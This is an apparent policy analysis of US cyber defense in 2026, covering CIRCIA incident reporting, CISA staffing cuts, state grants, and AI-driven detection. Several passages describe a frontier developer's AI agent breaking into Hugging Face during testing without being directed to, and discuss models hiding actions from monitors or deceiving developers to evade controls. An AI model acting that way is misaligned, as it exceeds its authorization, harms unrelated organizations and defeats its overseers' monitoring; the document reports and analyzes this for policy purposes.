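Some officials and experts emphasize old technology when explaining 2026's failures. In this view, AI exposes existing weaknesses rather than creating new ones. Mullin said that the November trouble came from pushing new technology "on top of really old computer systems". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser now at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told McMillan that the FAA's systems are "known to be ancient and really need an upgrade", though she named AI as an additional pressure. If they are right, the country mainly needs to do maintenance it has put off for decades. In August, the government's top information security official gave similar advice, urging stronger defenses for computer systems nationwide, according to Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026).

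GAO's February case supports this view fairly well, since the attacker's AI services did not create the weak passwords. Likewise, people wrote the flaws that models find in old code, and a patient human auditor might have found them. An air traffic system that cannot take new equipment without stopping flights was also fragile before frontier models existed.

The view accounts less well for the pace of discovery. A flaw does little harm until someone finds it. When discovery speeds up threefold, the same staff must handle three times as many flaws in the same time, even if all of those flaws are old. Geller treated the November outages as a preview of this problem.

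The Hugging Face breach is the hardest case for the view. An AI system broke into the company even though the system's developers had not meant to attack Hugging Face and no criminal had picked it as a target. The models may well have used an old weakness, but the attack came from a new source. Replacing old computers would make such break-ins harder without stopping agents from attempting them.

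The old-weakness view also allows for some optimism. If the number of old flaws is finite, models that find them quickly will eventually make software safer, as long as someone patches what they find. How soon that happens depends partly on whether programmers, and the AI models that now write much of their code, add new flaws more slowly than auditors remove old ones. It also depends on how long the least-equipped organizations take to install patches, and a utility with a 20-year-old control system may not have one available.

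## Reporting cyber incidents to the government

White quotes Leiserson as warning that without CIRCIA, private-sector incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way". US military officers use "soda straw" to describe the view from a drone camera, which shows one street in detail but nothing of the city around it. Leiserson probably meant that each agency would see only a small part of what is happening, and none would see the pattern.

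Suppose a criminal group uses one flaw in a login program to break into a bank, a hospital and a software company in the same week. The bank tells its regulator, and the hospital tells the Department of Health and Human Services. No regulator asks the software company to report break-ins, so it tells nobody. Each agency now knows of only one odd break-in. An official who saw all three cases would suspect a campaign and could warn everyone else who runs the program.

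*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a federal count of 22 agencies with cyber incident reporting requirements, along with 13 separate forms and 10 websites. Only three of those agencies accept another agency's form. CISA is best placed to combine the information from these reports, but it can require very little reporting itself. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

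### How CIRCIA is meant to work

Congress wrote CIRCIA to make this reporting mandatory. The attacks on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline had shown how much officials relied on victims to come forward, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Many federal agencies used SolarWinds software, and Colonial Pipeline carries fuel to the East Coast.

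The statute sets the deadlines and leaves most other details to CISA, which published a proposed rule in April 2024. The final text is not yet public, so what follows is based on the proposal and could change.

The proposal would require reports from any organization in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business under federal standards. Smaller organizations would also have to report if they meet a test for their sector. Those tests cover hospitals with at least 100 beds, the small rural hospitals that Medicare calls critical access hospitals, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and school districts with at least 1,000 students.

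**What they must report.** An incident counts if it has at least one of four effects, which Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, list:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, as when an intruder copies, alters or locks important data
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
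- a significant compromise that came through a third party, such as a cloud provider

An organization has 72 hours to report a covered incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred. If it pays a ransom, it has 24 hours after paying to report the payment, even if the attack was too minor to meet any of the four tests.

When Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, announced a revised reporting form in November, he said the agency now uses incident reports to "identify emerging cyber campaigns, warn potential targets" and strengthen collective defense. CIRCIA also requires CISA to publish anonymized findings every quarter. These would be the first regular public evidence on whether Leiserson's "coming storm" is arriving.

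Companies that report incidents receive some legal protections. The public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, and submitting one does not waive legal privilege. Regulators may not base an enforcement action on a report's contents. In *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks explains that these protections do not cover the underlying incident, so a regulator that learns of a breach some other way can still act on it. They also do not cover answers that CISA has to obtain by subpoena. A company that stays silent could face a referral to the Justice Department or, if it is a federal contractor, lose its eligibility for government work.

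In the 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations and produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years. It estimated that the rule would cost industry $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion over the same period.

### Why the rule is still unfinished

CIRCIA gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. The proposal came out roughly on time, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. It had already announced a delay, and Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported a new target of May 2026.

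The volume of objections caused part of the delay. Companies and trade groups filed hundreds of comments, many in favor of a narrower rule, and CISA decided to hear from them again at town halls. Then Congress let funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapse, so CISA could not hold the meetings scheduled for March 9 through April 2, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It held them in June instead. In July the administration moved the target to September.

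CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office on October 1. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the office has often cleared final rules within a few weeks. This rule was still pending on November 10 and, judging by Leiserson's testimony, on December 2. The review can take up to 90 days, or until December 30. A rule this expensive normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so companies are unlikely to have to file their first reports before February 2027, and CISA may give them longer.

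The funding lapse, which Congress caused, delayed the rule by some months, but most of the delay came from deciding who should report what.

### A hospital pays a ransom

Suppose the final rule matches the proposal and is in force by June 2027, and a 150-bed hospital uses a program that lets doctors log in from home.

| Date and time | What happens | What the hospital owes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, June 7, 9 a.m. | The program's maker publishes a patch and describes the flaw | Nothing; the hospital plans to install the patch at the weekend |
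| Wednesday, June 9, 2 a.m. | An attacker, whose AI agent has worked out how to use the flaw, gets in | Nothing, since nobody has noticed |
| Thursday, June 10, 8 a.m. | Staff find patient records locked and a ransom note | The 72-hour clock starts |
| Sunday, June 13, 8 a.m. | Staff are still working from paper charts | Incident report due at CISA |
| Monday, June 14, 3 p.m. | The hospital pays | The 24-hour clock starts |
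| Tuesday, June 15, 3 p.m. | The attacker sends a key, and staff begin unlocking records | Ransom report due at CISA |
| Monday, August 9 | Records work again | Last day to notify patients and the health department under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law |

If the hospital had paid before Sunday morning, it could have covered the incident and the payment in one report. If an investigator finds in late June that the attacker copied patient files as well as locking them, the hospital has to send CISA a supplemental report. It must also keep its logs and other evidence for two years.

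The reporting clock starts when staff reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the hospital can lawfully report 102 hours after the break-in. In that time, an attacker with an AI agent could try the same flaw on every hospital that runs the program. CISA's warning would come too late for most hospitals in the first wave and would mainly help those attacked a week or a month later. There may be many of these, since small hospitals are often slow to install patches.

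CISA might also never learn that this incident involved AI. The hospital saw only a ransom note and some strange logins. On its revised form, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), hacking techniques or an insider, and it uses a standard catalog of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK. Mascellino's account of the form mentions no question about AI. Even if CISA asked, victims often wouldn't know. CIRCIA should give officials a much better count of serious incidents, but only a rough idea of how many involved AI.

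### When a developer's own agent breaks in

While an AI developer is testing a frontier model, the agent could break into a company that has nothing to do with the test, much as happened to Hugging Face. The developer would have logs of what the agent did and when, but the victim might know only that someone got in.

CIRCIA would put the duty to report on the victim. Under the proposed rule, covered organizations would have to report incidents that they experience themselves, but the developer caused the breach rather than experiencing it. The developer might have to report if the agent also did substantial damage to the developer's own systems on its way out, but if the agent just used an internet connection that someone had left open, there may be nothing to report. The statute excludes good-faith break-ins that a system's owner has requested, such as security tests, but that exclusion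 would not apply here because the victim did not request the break-in.

Two state laws apply to developers directly. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both use the term "critical safety incident", and New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely.

| | CIRCIA (proposed rule) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
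|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The victim, if it is a covered organization | The developer of a frontier model | A frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Trigger | A substantial effect on the victim's systems, safety or operations | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
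| Who receives it | CISA | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| In force | Not yet | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it, though New York's deadline looks much tougher than California's. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model or having its weights (the numbers that make it work) stolen is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic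 risk.

An agent that breaks into a software company and copies some files would usually meet none of these tests. It might meet the last one if it had hidden its actions from the developer's monitors, though lawyers could dispute whether the risk had risen "materially". So the developer usually has nothing to report under either state law, and if the victim is too small for CIRCIA to cover, nobody has to report the incident.

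Other events would also slip through:

- An agent tries to break into a power company and fails. CIRCIA covers incidents that actually happen, and the state laws cover serious harm or deception.
- Someone builds an AI malware laboratory like the one GAO described. Its owner is hardly going to report it.
- A criminal uses an AI agent to lock the computers of a water system that serves 2,000 people. The system falls below the proposed threshold, even though it is the kind of organization Leiserson is most worried about.
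- A hurried patch takes down an airline. Nobody acted without authority, so this is not a cyber incident under CIRCIA, however many people it strands.

Failed attempts are probably the most valuable of these to know about. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A developer whose agent tried to break into a power company has learned something that other developers and the company would want to know. Morgan Plummer's proposal for developers to report serious incidents to federal regulators would close part of the gap if "serious" included failed attempts.

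### The objections to CIRCIA

Cost is the weakest of the common objections. CISA's figures come to about $4,400 per covered organization over 11 years, or roughly $400 a year. At least a third of covered organizations would never file a report, since there would be fewer reports than organizations. Much of the expense comes from reading the rule and keeping records. CISA might have estimated too low, since agencies have a reason to make their rules look cheap, but the true figure could be several times higher and still be small compared with the cost of one bad breach.

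But an average hides the burden at the worst moment. At the hospital, the people who have to write the Sunday report are probably also the ones trying to get the records back. According to Fein and colleagues, CISA replied at the June town halls that an organization can send what little it knows at first and add the rest later. That is a fair answer if the first form is short. CISA also signaled that it may be willing to ask for less.

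Duplicate reporting is a more serious complaint. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility can owe reports on one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Defense contractors have the same problem. Poireault writes that 72,000 contractors and subcontractors who already report to the Defense Department would also come under CIRCIA. Separate rules now nearing completion would require contractors across the government to report breaches of sensitive data within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*.

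CIRCIA exempts an organization from reporting to CISA if the law already requires it to send substantially similar information to another federal agency on a similar schedule, and that agency has agreed to share it with CISA. But in the proposed rule, CISA did not name any existing requirement that would qualify. At the town halls, it promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to revisiting the standard. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, was more optimistic in September. He said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The published text will show whether he was right, and a good test is how many existing reports CISA agrees to accept.

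Healey doubts that agencies can harmonize their rules until they know what they want the reports for. He argues that the purpose should determine both the deadline and the questions. This seems right, and it helps explain why the CIRCIA debate keeps returning to the same arguments. To warn other hospitals, CISA needs little more than the name of the login program and the attacker's method, but it needs them within hours. To work out whether attacks are becoming more common, it needs the cause, the damage and the cost, and it can wait a month for them. The proposed rule would use one detailed report, due within 72 hours, for both purposes. By then a warning is late, and the victim may not yet be able to give a reliable account.

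Many companies also think the rule covers too much. Town hall participants urged CISA to drop the size test, which covers any large company in one of the 16 sectors, whatever it does. A covered company may have to report an incident even if the affected system isn't critical. For example, a big hotel chain, which belongs to the commercial facilities sector, might have to report the loss of its booking system, though few people would call hotel bookings critical infrastructure. Participants warned that such reports would make the important ones harder to find. CISA asked them for specific wording and objective criteria but did not promise any changes.

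Narrowing the rule also has a drawback, because a criminal may try a new method on a hotel chain before using it on a hospital, and CISA can only spot the connection if both report. But if CISA has to exempt some organizations, it would do better to exempt the hotel chain than the small water system, which the proposal already exempts.

The hardest objection to answer is that CISA may lack the staff to handle the reports. Its estimate of 210,000 reports works out to more than 50 a day once the rule is in force. Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, that the agency was still trying to fill hundreds of vacancies while it finished the rule. If nobody reads the reports, companies will pay to file them and the government will still have a narrow view of cyber incidents. The revised form should help, because standard terms make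 it easier for software to match one report with another, but CISA would still need people to call a hospital and talk its staff through the next six hours.

Collecting the reports also creates a target for attackers. Some participants at the town halls pointed out that CISA would hold descriptions of many companies' systems, including flaws they had not yet fixed. An intruder who stole these descriptions would know where to attack next. CISA acknowledged the concern. The simplest remedy is to collect less information, which would also reduce the burden on victims.

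These objections justify a narrower report and a shorter first form, but not a much longer wait. CISA could revise a flawed rule after a year of real reports, when it would know far more about which questions were useful.

### Voluntary sharing and the 2015 law

CIRCIA is easy to confuse with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, partly because the debates over both have reached a decisive point in the same month. Unlike CIRCIA, the 2015 law doesn't require companies to share anything. It covers companies that choose to share signs of a threat, such as the internet address an attack came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, with the government or each other.

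The law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing threat information if they meet its conditions, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, so two rival banks can exchange information about an attacker without being accused of collusion.

In the hospital example, voluntary sharing could be about three days faster than required reporting. The hospital's staff could send the attacker's address to other hospitals on Thursday afternoon, and those hospitals could block it that evening. CISA might not receive the required report until Sunday. Voluntary sharing also covers failed attacks, which CIRCIA does not. But companies choose when to share, and a victim that is embarrassed or afraid of its regulator may not. A count of incidents based on voluntary reports would be badly skewed, so the government needs CIRCIA even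 if voluntary sharing works well.

The 2015 law was due to last 10 years. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a fight over government funding. Congress revived it about six weeks later and has since kept it in force through short extensions, the latest of which expires on December 11. Three dozen business groups, by Geller's count, want a 10-year renewal and hope to attach it to the annual defense authorization bill, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The defense bill is attractive because Congress passes it nearly every year, and a senator who objects to one provision will find it harder to block the whole bill.

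Rand Paul has done the most to hold up a long renewal. He wants to attach limits on CISA, which he accuses of pressing social media companies to suppress lawful speech. Supporters of a clean renewal reply that the law is about malicious files and internet addresses, and that Congress can settle the speech dispute separately. They have the better argument on the substance, but Paul has been willing to use the deadline as leverage.

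If the law lapses on December 11, the voluntary system will lose much of its legal protection before the mandatory one has started. Companies could still share information, and CISA could still shield some voluntary reports from disclosure under a separate program for critical infrastructure information. But a bank that wanted to warn a competitor would no longer have the law's protections against lawsuits and antitrust claims, and some banks' lawyers would probably tell them to wait.

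## Federal cyber agencies and help for organizations that cannot defend themselves

Even a prompt warning from CISA does little for a water utility that has nobody to act on it. Leiserson told the subcommittees that the government "needs to stand in" for such organizations, according to White, and his written statement asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". The government would need stronger agencies to stand in for anyone, but expanding CISA so it could send more warnings wouldn't be enough. The government would also have to do some of these organizations' defensive work for them.

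### One flaw at a bank and at a water utility

A bank and a small water utility use the same program to let staff log in from home. On day 0, the program's maker releases a patch for a serious flaw. Only the first row of this table is based on a reported figure, the average for when attackers start using a flaw, which the reporter Nicole Perlroth gave in November, and the rest is invented.

| Day | Bank | Small water utility |
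|---|---|---|
| -7 | Attackers start using the flaw, and nobody at the bank knows | Nobody at the utility knows either |
| 0 | The notice reaches a security center with staff on duty, who look up which machines run the program | The notice goes to the contractor who set up the program |
| 1 | Staff block outside logins and test the patch on a copy of the system | Nothing happens |
| 3 | The patch is on every machine, and staff search the logs for intruders | Nothing happens |
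| 19 | | The contractor reads the notice on a monthly visit and asks the control system's maker whether its software will still run after the change |
| 40 | | The maker says yes |
| 48 | | The contractor installs the patch while an operator runs the pumps by hand; there are no logs to search |

The contractor needs one afternoon to install the patch. The utility spends the rest of the time waiting: 19 days for someone to read the notice, 21 for the maker to answer, and eight for an operator to have a free day.

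Many real organizations are no quicker. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that organizations fully fixed only about 54% of serious flaws in network-edge equipment, such as remote-login gateways, during the year. The median fix took 32 days. A utility with no technical staff is probably slower. Kristin Darby (2026), Tennessee's chief information officer, told a House Homeland Security subcommittee in May that governments have often patched monthly, which she said is no longer enough.

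AI widens the gap because it speeds up attackers, while software can't speed up the utility's slowest steps. If attackers need 30 days after the patch to work out how to use the flaw, the bank is not exposed and the utility is exposed for 18 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the bank is exposed for two days and the utility for 47, so the gap grows from 18 days to 45.

It stops growing there, because if attackers start a week before the patch exists, both organizations get the same eight extra days of exposure. During that week, defense depends on spotting the intruder, which the bank is also better placed to do because it keeps logs and employs people to read them.

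AI also saves defenders time, but GAO lists cost, a shortage of AI skills and trouble fitting the tools into existing systems among the obstacles to using it. A large bank has the money to overcome all three. At the utility, an AI tool could write a clear summary of the notice on day 0, but the contractor would still not get to it until day 19.

Banks also have federal examiners who ask about their security. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, reported that the leaders of four financial regulators told House lawmakers on December 1 that they were being "vigilant" about cyber threats. They were answering questions after a breach of a Treasury system, so supervision does not guarantee security. But a bank that took 48 days to patch its login program would probably have to explain the delay to someone, while most small water utilities would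 not.

### The help available now

CISA offers several free services. It scans the internet-facing systems of utilities that sign up and sends them regular reports of the flaws it finds. It publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using, which helps small organizations decide what to patch first. It also has advisers around the country who visit operators and run practice exercises.

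In the example, a scan could cut the first delay from 19 days to about a week if someone at the utility reads the report, but it would not shorten the other 29 days. CISA's free help is generally better at identifying problems than at fixing them.

Local governments had another free source of help in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs. It provided monitoring and other services to 18,000 state and local bodies and infrastructure operators, including public hospitals, utilities and schools, according to *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026). The federal government has since withdrawn part of MS-ISAC's funding. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill in June to restore it and wrote to every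 governor asking for support, according to *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

For a while, states could not even use federal grants to make up the loss, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which administers the money, barred them from spending it on MS-ISAC services. In July it narrowed the ban to membership fees that bundle several services, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says governments can now use grants for membership as well.

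The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program is the main federal source of money for this work. Congress created it in 2021 for four years. States must pass at least 80% of their grants to local governments.

The program's legal authority lapsed in September 2025. Morris, in *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal*, and Coyle, in *HR 7147 and HR 7148 Passed in House*, report that Congress revived it for a few months and then extended it to September 30, 2026. But Quinlan wrote in September that the program had expired in 2025 and that Congress had not renewed it. The accounts differ less than they seem to, because an extension keeps a program legal without adding money. Darby said in May that Tennessee had already allocated all its available funds.

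The grant program's extension ran out on September 30. The stopgap law that keeps the 2015 information-sharing law in force until December 11 also extended a fund for modernizing federal technology and a system that protects federal networks, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The grant program's exact legal status since September 30 is unclear, but in November technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to reauthorize it, according to StateTech Magazine's *States to Congress* (2026).

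A longer renewal has been possible for a year. The House passed the *PILLAR Act*, which would continue the program through 2033, but the bill stalled in the Senate. In June a coalition of state and local associations asked senators for $300 million for one year, roughly what the program had received annually.

That is a small sum for the job. If states passed on the required 80%, or $240 million, and divided it equally among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, each would get about $2,700, less than one technician's pay for a month.

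Tennessee's experience shows that grant money buys more when a state buys for everyone. Darby testified that the state received about $21 million over four rounds of grants and kept only 5% for administration. It spent the rest on protecting 89,684 computers and other devices, training 21,236 local employees, and other work. Even if the whole sum had gone to the devices, the federal cost would have been about $234 each. Some of the money paid outside companies to run security tools for towns that had no computer staff.

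The evidence that this made Tennessee safer is encouraging but limited. Organizations there answer the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, an annual questionnaire that scores governments' security from 1 to 7. Among the 208 that completed it three years in a row, the average score for detecting attacks rose from 2.98 to 4.05. But these were the organizations motivated enough to keep answering, and they scored themselves. A 4 means an organization has partly written down its procedures, and it isn't putting them into practice until it reaches 5. Since July, federal grant recipients no longer have to complete the questionnaire, so officials may lose even this rough measure.

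Some towns find the grants hard to use. According to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026), critics object that recipients must put up matching funds. Darby wants Congress to lower the local share and add an emergency fund that approves requests within days, because the current grants take months, which is too long for a utility with an attacker already in its systems.

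The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is running the Fragile Foundations Sprint, a 100-day volunteer project for operators of services that people need to stay alive and safe, such as water, electricity and medical care. It began on September 3 and is due to finish on December 10, according to IST's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026). Leiserson is on the project's team. Joshua Corman, who leads IST's public safety work, devised the project, according to *IST Launches the Fragile Foundations Sprint to Confront AI Cyber Disruption* (2026).

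Five groups are working out which failures would do the most harm, what equipment suppliers could do, what advice small operators can follow, which unusual remedies might work, and what policymakers should change. The advice group thinks most guidance suits large companies protecting secrets, whereas a water utility mainly has to keep the water running. It advises operators, "if you can’t protect it, disconnect it," and proposes a drill in which an operator runs for a day without the internet.

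This would have worked well in the example, because with remote logins switched off, the flaw in the login program would not have mattered, even without a patch. But an operator would have to drive to the plant when an alarm goes off at 2 a.m. That is a nuisance for a utility with a plant across town, and it may be unworkable for one that covers half a rural county with three employees.

The group on unusual remedies has a harder job. The project's description mentions BrickerBot, a program that disabled insecure devices on the internet, apparently without regard for the medical devices that ran the same software. The case is relevant to how far officials should go when they "stand in" for an organization. In 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, removed backdoors that attackers had left on hundreds of email servers, without first asking the owners. Doing the same to a computer that controls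 pumps could cut off a town's water, so an official acting for the utility needs someone on site who knows the plant.

The sprint's results are not out yet, and it can offer advice and tools but no permanent staff.

### CISA after the cuts

CISA had about 3,400 employees when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut CISA's authorized positions from 3,732 to 2,649, and its budget from about $2.9 billion to about $2.4 billion. The authorized figures are higher than the employee counts because the agency had never filled all its positions. By September 2026 it had hundreds of vacant positions and was trying to hire again.

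Congress helped shrink CISA. CyberScoop reported that appropriators went along with much of what Trump wanted for the agency's total budget in the Department of Homeland Security's funding bill. In an explanatory statement, they also wrote that the agency "shall not reduce staffing" so far that it can't carry out its duties, including those to state and local governments. Agencies usually follow such statements but aren't legally bound by them.

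In April, House testimony from FDD (2026), the think tank Leiserson advises, criticized the administration for cutting key offices and closing channels for working with companies. It added that Congress had "not done much better", because unrelated partisan fights had blocked cybersecurity bills. Colin Ahern, New York State's director of security and intelligence, made the same complaint about the administration in May in almost the same words, so the two statements are probably a single assessment.

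Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee for director, said little at his Senate confirmation hearing on November 19 about how he would restore the agency. But he said its "sole purpose" was to give resources and information to defenders in state and local government and the private sector, according to Geller.

That is a reasonable account of what CISA does now, but Leiserson wants something broader. Information is useful to an organization that has defenders to act on it, and the utility in the example has only a contractor who comes once a month.

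LoSapio also denied that anyone attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, which won't win him support from Democrats. If the Senate doesn't vote before this Congress ends in early January, Trump will have to nominate him again, this time to a Senate that Democrats control.

Nobody outside CISA has a full picture of what the agency can no longer do. In August, five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO to study the cuts because, they said, Congress did not know enough about them (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*). Such studies often take a year or more, so the new Congress will probably have to write its first CISA budget without the results. The study would be more useful if it identified which services have slowed or disappeared, since a headcount alone doesn't show whether a rural hospital can still get help.

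Rebuilding CISA would improve warnings, help after an attack, and the handling of incident reports, but it would not by itself enable the government to defend small organizations that cannot defend themselves. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If all 3,400 of CISA's employees in early 2025 had worked only on these systems, each would have been responsible for about 15, leaving no one to help schools or hospitals. States, contractors or neighboring utilities would have to do most of the hands-on work, with federal funding. Leiserson's requests to rebuild CISA and to help these organizations therefore need separate budgets, since Congress could fully fund the rebuilding of CISA and still do little for small organizations.

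### Leaving it to agencies and states

The administration would have the federal government do less of this work. In a March 2025 executive order, Trump argued that states, local governments and individuals are best placed to prepare for emergencies, including cyberattacks. In the budget request that proposed the CISA cuts, the administration also argued that the agency had strayed from its core mission and duplicated programs elsewhere.

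There are good reasons to rely on states. A state official is more likely than a federal one to know which water systems share a contractor and which town has just lost its only technician. Tennessee had no legal duty to help its local governments, yet it dealt with more than 1,500 organizations. One small Tennessee town with no dedicated technical staff completed the national questionnaire and became eligible for a grant.

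But Tennessee did this with federal money. Darby said the state pays for its own cybersecurity, but its local governments depend heavily on the grants and without them would lose monitoring that requires a yearly subscription. State technology and security chiefs need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and healthcare, according to a report covered in September by *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026). After attackers hit water systems in nine states this summer, state and federal lawmakers proposed new funding, according to *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026).

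This approach can reach an organization with no security staff, and may be the best way to do so, if the state is willing and somebody pays for it. Moving responsibility to the states while letting the grants run out would make a town's protection depend on its state's budget, and attackers looking for the easiest water system to breach can choose one in any state.

Leaving decisions to federal agencies has a different limit. The executive branch can work with software makers to find and patch flaws sooner, as the June executive order intended, and every customer benefits from an earlier patch. In the example, though, day 0 would come earlier but the 48 days that follow would not get shorter.

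### Private leadership

Representative Nancy Mace suggested that private organizations may need to lead. That works best where a company can protect its customers without their having to do anything. If the login program's maker ran it as an online service, as Microsoft does with email, the maker could patch it for the bank and the utility on the same afternoon. A maker could also prevent anyone from setting a blank password, and the utility wouldn't need to hire anyone for either measure.

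It works much less well for equipment the utility already owns. The maker of a 20-year-old control system earns little from answering the contractor's question quickly, and might prefer to sell a new system. In its sprint, IST is asking whether suppliers serve small operators or mainly better-funded ones. It has also floated a version of "Cash for Clunkers", the 2009 federal program that paid drivers to trade in old cars, for equipment that can no longer be patched. The idea is sensible, but it needs public money, so the private sector would hardly be leading.

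Charity can fill some of the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology announced in 2025 that Craig Newmark's foundation gave $3.2 million over two years to UnDisruptable27, the institute's water and hospital project. This is generous for one donor, but $1.6 million a year is about half of 1% of what the states want for one year of grants. Private groups can test ideas and show which ones work, but they can't promise to help 50,000 water systems next year, and no one can hold them to account if they don't.

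### AI-driven detection and response

Sam Rubin's proposal addresses the week before a patch exists. According to White, he told the subcommittees that defenders should use AI "to drive autonomous detection and response", so that software finds an intruder and contains the attack without waiting for a person to read every alert.

Software on each computer records which files open, which accounts log in, and which other machines the computer contacts, and learns what is normal. If the contractor's account logs in from another country at 3 a.m. and starts copying files, the software can disconnect the computer within seconds and alert someone. It can do this even if no one knows about the flaw that let the intruder in.

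Vendors also see a use for AI in repairing old systems. According to a witness statement published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), most successful attacks exploit outdated systems, and AI can help modernize them faster than before. That may be right for software, where an AI agent can rewrite old code in days, but the utility would still need money for a new pump controller.

Rubin was speaking of people in security operations centers, which the organizations Leiserson described don't have. According to IST's sprint, these organizations are "unlikely to deploy AI-powered defenses." But Tennessee's experience suggests that Rubin's tools can reach them. The state bought such monitoring as a managed service, so the town needed to install the program and the vendor's staff did the monitoring. With AI sorting the alerts, the same number of analysts could presumably cover more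 towns at a lower cost per town. This is a better argument for Rubin's approach than the one about overloaded security teams, though it depends on grants or some other buyer to pay for the service.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make more use of defensive AI, along with stricter testing of models (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer recommended giving government agencies more access to AI security tools. Both recommendations would help agencies first. A small utility would benefit only if an agency used the tools on its behalf, for example if CISA's scans tested whether a flaw was really open to attack and someone then called the contractor on day 1.

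Automatic response carries a particular risk at a utility. If an office computer is disconnected by mistake, someone loses a morning's work, but disconnecting the machine that controls chlorine levels could make the water unsafe. GAO's policy options include requiring a person to approve serious actions that an AI system proposes, and keeping a simpler backup for when the system fails. The bank has a person on duty to approve such actions, but the utility may have no one there at 3 a.m., so the software has to act alone or wait.

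A remote analyst could make the decision if they had an operator's phone number and a plan, agreed in advance, for which machines are safe to cut off. Many older controllers can't run the monitoring software, so the choice is still between replacing them, which is expensive, and taking them offline, which requires an operator who can run the plant without an internet connection.

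## Existing law or new duties for AI developers

The sharpest disagreement on December 2 was over whether Congress should place new duties on the AI developers whose models had broken into Hugging Face and other organizations. As far as press reports show, Leiserson took little part in this dispute, and most of his recommendations don't depend on its outcome.

### What each side wants

Representative Eric Burlison pointed to the laws against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers. He wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate" before Congress writes new ones, according to White, and he worried about duplicate and obsolete rules. But he also called for stronger federal privacy protections at the same hearing, because AI developers are collecting more and more data.

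His warning that rules age quickly applies especially to rules that set technical thresholds. California's SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. In a few years that threshold may cover models that pose little concern and miss smaller ones that are dangerous. A duty to take reasonable care should last much longer, because courts judge care by what people knew at the time.

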